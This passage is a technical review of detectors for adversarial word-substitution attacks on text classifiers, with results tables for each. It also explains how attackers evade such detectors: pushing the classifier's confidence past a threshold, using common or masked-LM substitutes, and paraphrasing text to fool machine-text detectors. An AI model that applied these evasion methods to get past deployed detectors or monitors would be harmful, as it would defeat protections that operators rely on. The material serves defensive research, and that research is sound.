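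The classifier gets every adversarial text wrong, so a fairer comparison of confidence would use only OOD texts that it also gets wrong. The Yelp test set has 38,000 reviews, so at an accuracy of 95.4% it would provide about 1,750 of these.

Length could be another cue that helps an IMDB classifier recognise SST-2 texts, which are about a tenth as long as IMDB texts. Chiang and Lee did not match the lengths. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* found that the total probability a language model gives a text is highly sensitive to length, so it used an average per token instead. The distance score may also be sensitive to length.

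IMDB and Yelp reviews have similar median lengths (161 and 152 words), so comparing them partly controls for length. The first stage still had an AUROC of 0.96 for this pair with BERT and 0.95 with RoBERTa, so length can't be the only cue. But these were the lowest AUROCs for the IMDB classifiers, and the estimates above suggest that many Yelp reviews passed the threshold. Yelp is also closer to IMDB in subject than AG News is, so the result doesn't show how much length contributed. Cutting all the texts to the same number of words would give a clearer answer.

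In the second stage, the choice of clean texts probably helped the detector. The classifier had labelled all of them correctly, because the attacks skip texts it gets wrong. A classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so its ordinary mistakes would be harder to distinguish from attacks. Yoo and colleagues took their clean texts from the whole test set, including texts the classifier had mislabelled.

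The effect is probably moderate when the classifier is accurate. BERT mislabels about 5.8% of AG News items without any attack. If the detector did no better than chance at telling those items from adversarial ones, adding them to the clean group would lower its AUROC for TextFooler from 0.97 to about 0.94. The bias could also be partly offset because many of the clean texts were originals that an attack had flipped. These may lie closer to the decision boundary, and the classifier may be less confident about them than about the average correctly labelled text.

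## Whether the differences hold against other attacks

Chiang and Lee found low confidence and unusual last-layer vectors in adversarial text. These differences may depend on the fact that their four attacks stop searching as soon as the label changes.

### Where the search stops

Suppose an attack replaces one word at a time in a positive review, and the classifier's probability for "negative" rises from 0.03 to 0.14, then 0.31, then 0.52. An ordinary attack stops there, after three swaps, just past the decision boundary. A detector that flags every text with a maximum probability below 0.9 will catch it. If the attack makes three more swaps and reaches 0.71, 0.86 and 0.95, the same detector does not flag the final text.

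TextFooler adds to the effect because, among the swaps that change the label, it picks the one that best preserves the text's meaning rather than the one that makes the classifier most confident.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, made attacks that keep going. They call the results far-boundary adversarial examples. With F for the classifier, x′ for the altered text and p for the classifier's probability, they add one condition to the usual definition:

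p(F(x′) | x′) ≥ ε

The classifier must give its wrong label a probability of at least ε. The researchers set ε to 0.9 for reviews and news so that the classifier's average confidence was roughly the same on altered and natural texts.

In one sports item, TextFooler replaced "rock" with "trembles" in "the Steelers still rock with six rings", and the classifier chose a wrong label with a probability of 57%. Also replacing "still" with "again" raised that probability to 95%.

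The extra steps had little effect on TextFooler's performance. On SST-2, its success rate fell from 95.1% to 94.8%, and its query count rose from 95 to 108. On AG News, its success rate fell from 81.4% to 77.4%, and BAE's already low rate fell from 14.3% to 9.7%. Crowd workers rated the far-boundary reviews almost as highly for meaning as the ordinary ones (3.90 against 3.96 out of 5 on SST-2). They didn't rate news items, and in one of these the attack changed an investment over five years to one over five decades.

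The table compares two detectors on TextFooler's attacks against BERT. One uses maximum probability, and the other, Yoo and colleagues' density detector, measures how unusual the last layer's vector is. "Caught" is the share of adversarial texts flagged when the detector is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of clean ones.

| Dataset | Detector | Caught, ordinary | Caught, far-boundary | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, far-boundary |
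|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | maximum probability | 64.0% | 31.2% | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| | density | 62.9% | 31.9% | 0.865 | 0.815 |
| AG News | maximum probability | 95.2% | 82.0% | 0.975 | 0.915 |
| | density | 96.0% | 71.9% | 0.970 | 0.925 |
| Yelp | maximum probability | 73.9% | 66.0% | 0.906 | 0.871 |
| | density | 72.0% | 31.5% | 0.896 | 0.827 |

The worst result on these three datasets was for BAE on SST-2, where maximum probability caught 12.8% of the far-boundary texts, while flagging texts at random would have caught 10%.

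Yin and colleagues describe existing detectors as worse than random guessing on far-boundary adversarial texts, which is misleading. They compare F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of warnings that are correct, and their benchmark of 0.5 is what a detector would score by flagging half of all texts at random. The density detector scored 0.45 on TextFooler's far-boundary SST-2 reviews, which is below that benchmark but above the roughly 0.17 that a random detector would score if it could flag only 10% of texts.

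The AUROCs also stayed above 0.8 for TextFooler, even for maximum probability, although average confidence was about the same on clean and altered texts. This is probably because most clean texts have a maximum probability very close to 1, while a few have a much lower one that brings the average down. An altered text at 0.93 would still rank below most clean texts. An attacker who aimed for 0.99 would remove more of this difference.

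### Two measures of uncertainty

A classifier can assign a high probability to a prediction that is easy to change. Yin and colleagues' detector, ADDMU, tests for this in two ways.

The first uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. Developers normally disable it once training ends. ADDMU leaves it on and runs the same text through the classifier N times, with N = 10 and a dropout rate of 20%. If p_ij is the probability of class i in run j, p̄_i is its average over the runs and C is the number of classes, the model uncertainty is

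MU(x) = (1/C) Σ_i (1/N) Σ_j (p_ij − p̄_i)²

The second measure keeps the network fixed and changes the text. ADDMU makes 100 copies, hides between 10% and 40% of the tokens in each, and records how much of the predicted class's probability remains. With y for the class predicted from the full text and x₁ to x_M for the M copies, the data uncertainty is

DU(x) = (1/M) Σ_j (1 − p_y(x_j))

A clean review usually contains several words that support its label, so hiding some of them should have little effect on how it is classified. An adversarial text's label depends on a few words chosen by the attack, and many of the copies with hidden words will lack at least one of those.

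ADDMU combines the two measures by multiplying their p-values, following a method of the statistician Ronald Fisher. Each p-value is the share of clean training texts with at least as much uncertainty. If 8% of clean texts have at least as much model uncertainty and 5% have at least as much data uncertainty, the product is 0.004. For independent measures, this corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.026, which is stronger evidence than either measure gives alone.

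ADDMU detected 62.0% of TextFooler's far-boundary texts on SST-2, 97.5% on AG News and 72.8% on Yelp. Its detection rates for ordinary adversarial texts were only two to six points higher. On the far-boundary SST-2 texts, model uncertainty alone had an AUROC of 0.854, data uncertainty alone 0.845, and the two combined 0.880. So the classifiers' high confidence in these errors was less stable than their confidence in clean text. ADDMU runs the classifier at least 110 times per text, while maximum probability needs only one run.

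ADDMU missed some altered texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to relabel altered reviews. For BAE attacks on SST-2, the workers reversed the original label for 59.7% of the texts the detector had missed and 13.6% of those it had caught. In one missed text, the attack had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". The classifier's new label was correct, so there was no particular reason to expect high uncertainty.

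### Rare words

Other detectors look for signs of the substitution itself. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compared how often the replaced words and their substitutes occur in the classifier's training data. When PWWS attacked a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB, a typical replaced word occurred about 990 times and its substitute about 80 times.

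A baseline that replaced random words with random WordNet synonyms produced a larger gap in word frequency, from about 2,000 occurrences to 30, so the search does not cause the gap. Because most words in running text are common and a thesaurus lists common and rare words together, almost any swap from a thesaurus will produce a rarer word.

Their detector, FGWS, reverses the swaps:

1. It finds every word in the text that is rarer than a set threshold.
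2. For each, it collects the WordNet synonyms and a few neighbours in the GloVe embedding, and substitutes the most frequent of these if it is more common than the word in the text.
3. It runs the classifier on both versions. If the probability of the predicted class falls by more than a second threshold, it flags the text.

PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labelled negative with a probability of 56.3%. FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", which returned the label to positive at 99.9% and lowered the probability of "negative" by about 56 points.

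FGWS caught 76.4% of PWWS's adversarial texts on IMDB and 65.6% on SST-2, with false alarms on about 9% and 11% of clean texts. Continuing to swap words past the decision boundary doesn't help an attacker evade FGWS, because each further swap is likely to add another rare word. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, FGWS's AUROC against TextFooler on Yelp rose from 0.806 for ordinary adversarial texts to 0.894 for far-boundary ones.

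An attacker can make detection harder by changing the source of the substitute words. BAE takes its substitutes from a masked language model, which seldom produces rare words, and FGWS's AUROC against BAE was as low as 0.60 on SST-2. An attacker could also keep the thesaurus and use only substitutes as common as the original word. In a preliminary test, this rule made the attacks much weaker because it left fewer candidates.

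### Low density in the last layer

Yoo and colleagues' density detector makes no assumption about which words an attack will use. Like Chiang and Lee's distance score, it models each class of training texts as a Gaussian distribution, but it uses only the last layer and measures the distance to the predicted class.

The detector first uses kernel principal component analysis to keep only the 100 directions, which can be curved, along which the training texts vary most. This removes the near-zero variances that can distort the distance. The detector then estimates the centre and spread of each class from the most tightly packed subset of its texts, slightly more than half of them, because stray training texts would inflate the estimated spread and make unusual vectors look normal.

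Yoo and colleagues tested 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, and their method had the highest AUROC in 29. The exception was the PWWS attack on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS scored 0.867 and their method scored 0.866. The perplexity detector flags texts to which GPT-2 assigns low probability.

| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | FGWS | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.769 | 0.871 | 0.977 |
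| | PWWS | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.952 |
| | BAE | 0.673 | 0.709 | 0.969 |
| | TF-adjusted | 0.679 | 0.784 | 0.987 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 0.910 | 0.842 | 0.969 |
| | PWWS | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.954 |
| | BAE | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.969 |
| | TF-adjusted | 0.733 | 0.719 | 0.975 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.877 |
| | PWWS | 0.734 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| | BAE | 0.670 | 0.603 | 0.810 |

The first two detectors do worse against BAE and TF-adjusted, whose substitutes fit the text better. On IMDB and AG News, the density detector's performance hardly changes from one attack to another. Its AUROCs against misspellings were 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for perplexity.

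This consistency probably arises because all the attacks push a text out of one class and stop before it is well inside another. Yin and colleagues found that the adversarial texts the density detector caught had a small gap in probability between the two most likely classes, while those it missed had a large one.

The density detector's performance may also depend on the type of classifier. When Yin and colleagues attacked a recurrent network trained on SST-2, the detector's F1 score against TextFooler was 0.156, about what random flagging would achieve. FGWS scored 0.862 and ADDMU 0.937.

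### Attackers who know the detector

Yoo and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows that the detector relies on the last layer but cannot read the classifier's parameters. As in Yin and colleagues' far-boundary attack, this attacker continues until the classifier gives the wrong class a probability above 0.9. On IMDB, the density detector's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.947 for TextFooler against BERT and from 0.972 to 0.920 for PWWS against RoBERTa. The FGWS and perplexity detectors both improved, and in the second case FGWS reached 0.953, higher than the density detector.

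Those losses look milder than the ones on Yelp, partly because AUROC understates them. On Yelp, the density detector's AUROC fell by only seven points, but the share of attacks it caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell by more than half.

Yoo and colleagues countered the stronger attacks by briefly training the classifier to give all classes similar probabilities on 80 ordinary adversarial texts. This moved such texts away from the classes in the last layer. The density detector's AUROC against the stronger attacks recovered to between 0.942 and 0.956, with no loss of accuracy on clean text.

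Yoo and colleagues then raised the attacker's target to 0.99, to approximate someone who can read the classifier's parameters and attack the density score directly. The resulting texts evaded the detector, but they had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals, so a person or a different kind of detector could notice them. An attacker who actually optimised the density score might find better texts. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that in image research, attackers with partial knowledge of a detector have defeated it easily.

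An attacker may also want the detector to raise false alarms, so that people stop trusting its warnings. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes changes to a text that set off an attack detector while the classifier's label stays correct. A defence based on the classifier's confidence restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%.

### Nine attacks instead of four

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) extended the earlier benchmark to nine attacks, including TextBugger, DeepWordBug, Pruthi and colleagues' misspelling attack, and a second genetic attack.

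Their own detector, LAROUSSE, also works on the last layer but doesn't assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. It splits the space in two with a randomly placed flat boundary and measures the share of the class's training texts that lie on the same side as the new text. This share is usually large for a text in the middle of its class and often small for one at the edge. The score is the average share over 10,000 splits.

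| Detector | BERT: AUROC | BERT: false alarms | RoBERTa: AUROC | RoBERTa: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity | 0.761 | 58.4% | 0.777 | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.888 | 49.7% | 0.899 | 44.1% |
| LAROUSSE | 0.920 | 32.1% | 0.934 | 29.0% |

The false alarm rate is the share of clean texts that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the attacks. At that threshold, a system with this detector would reject more than a quarter of its honest users' texts, despite the detector's AUROC of 0.934.

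Results also varied widely around these averages. On SST-2, LAROUSSE's false-alarm rate ranged from under 10% for TF-adjusted to over 70% for the misspelling attack. On IMDB, drawing a different sample of clean texts could change the false-alarm rate by more than 30 percentage points. Perplexity was the weakest detector overall, but it beat the Mahalanobis distance against DeepWordBug, whose random letters make a text very improbable under a language model. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of score.

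The LAROUSSE paper argues that its method resists gradient-based attacks because the score has no usable gradient. This offers limited protection, since most attacks on text find their changes by trial and error, without gradients.

### Words that look replaced

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similarity between word-substitution attacks and the training of the language model ELECTRA. During that training, one network hides about 15% of a text's tokens and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the original tokens from the replacements. A word-substitution attack also leaves a text with some of its words replaced by plausible alternatives.

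RTD-Guard uses the finished discriminator without further training. It masks the five tokens that look most like replacements and runs the victim classifier on the text before and after. If c is the class predicted for the original input x, and x^m is the masked version, the score is

S = (p_c(x) − p_c(x^m))²

RTD-Guard flags a text when S is above 0.09, which means a probability changed by more than 0.3. In one news item, TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the label moved from science and technology to world news with a probability of 0.54. When RTD-Guard masked the suspicious tokens, the probability of science and technology returned to 0.96. That left at most 0.04 for world news, a drop of at least 0.50, so S was at least 0.25.

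Zhu and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with three datasets and the same four attacks that Yoo and colleagues used. The method had the best results in 11 of the 12 combinations, with AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.989. Deleting the suspicious tokens worked almost as well as masking them, so finding the right tokens seems to matter more than how the detector removes them.

Its results against BAE are the most informative, with AUROCs of about 0.98 on all three datasets. BAE fills gaps with a masked language model, as ELECTRA's first network does, so BAE's substitutes are similar to those the discriminator learned to recognise.

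The tests leave out SST-2, on which the earlier detectors did worst. Masking five tokens in a 16-word review would remove nearly a third of it and could change the label of many clean texts. The tests also leave out far-boundary examples, although Zhu and colleagues give closeness to the boundary as one reason masking works. ADDMU's data uncertainty provides some indirect evidence that masking might still work on these examples, since it also hides words and still responded to far-boundary texts. The ELECTRA discriminator is public, so an attacker could run it and discard every substitute it marks as a replacement, though this would leave fewer words to choose from.

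### When a language model rewrites the text

None of these five detection studies tested an attack that rewrites whole sentences. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks because they seldom succeed and often distort the meaning, but the supporting work they cite dates from 2019 and 2021, before attacks that use large language models. Any claim about which traces would still appear after a fluent rewrite is therefore mostly inference.

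The differences in word rarity and perplexity probably would not hold against other attacks. FGWS and perplexity already do poorly against BAE. GPT-4o's rewrites of political claims had lower perplexity than the human-written originals, so a detector that flags improbable text would have scored the rewrites as more normal.

Signs of replaced words should also be weaker when an attack rewrites the whole sentence. The discriminator detects tokens that don't fit their context, but rewriting changes the context as well.

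How close a rewritten text lands to the decision boundary depends on how the attacker searches. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell a score of 0.52 from one of 0.95, so a successful rewrite may land anywhere on the wrong side of the boundary. Most of the rewrites by Sultana and colleagues kept their wrong label after a further paraphrase. If those errors don't depend on a few exact words, masking words may not expose them.

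An unusual hidden-layer vector seems the most likely trace to remain, because it reflects the whole text. But it might appear for a different reason, because a language model's style could make a rewrite look unfamiliar to a classifier trained on human writing. The rewrite would then look unfamiliar from the first layers onwards, as natural OOD text does, and Chiang and Lee's two-stage detector would label it OOD. The detector would probably do the same to an honest review that its writer had polished with a language model.

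A defender could instead look for signs of machine authorship, but detectors of machine-written text are easy to fool. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphrasing model against several detectors, reducing the share of machine text the detectors caught to 2.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Light edits to human writing cause the opposite error. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), inserting invisible characters led detectors to flag up to 98% of human documents as machine-written. These errors were most common for short texts, and many of the reviews and messages that classifiers label are short.
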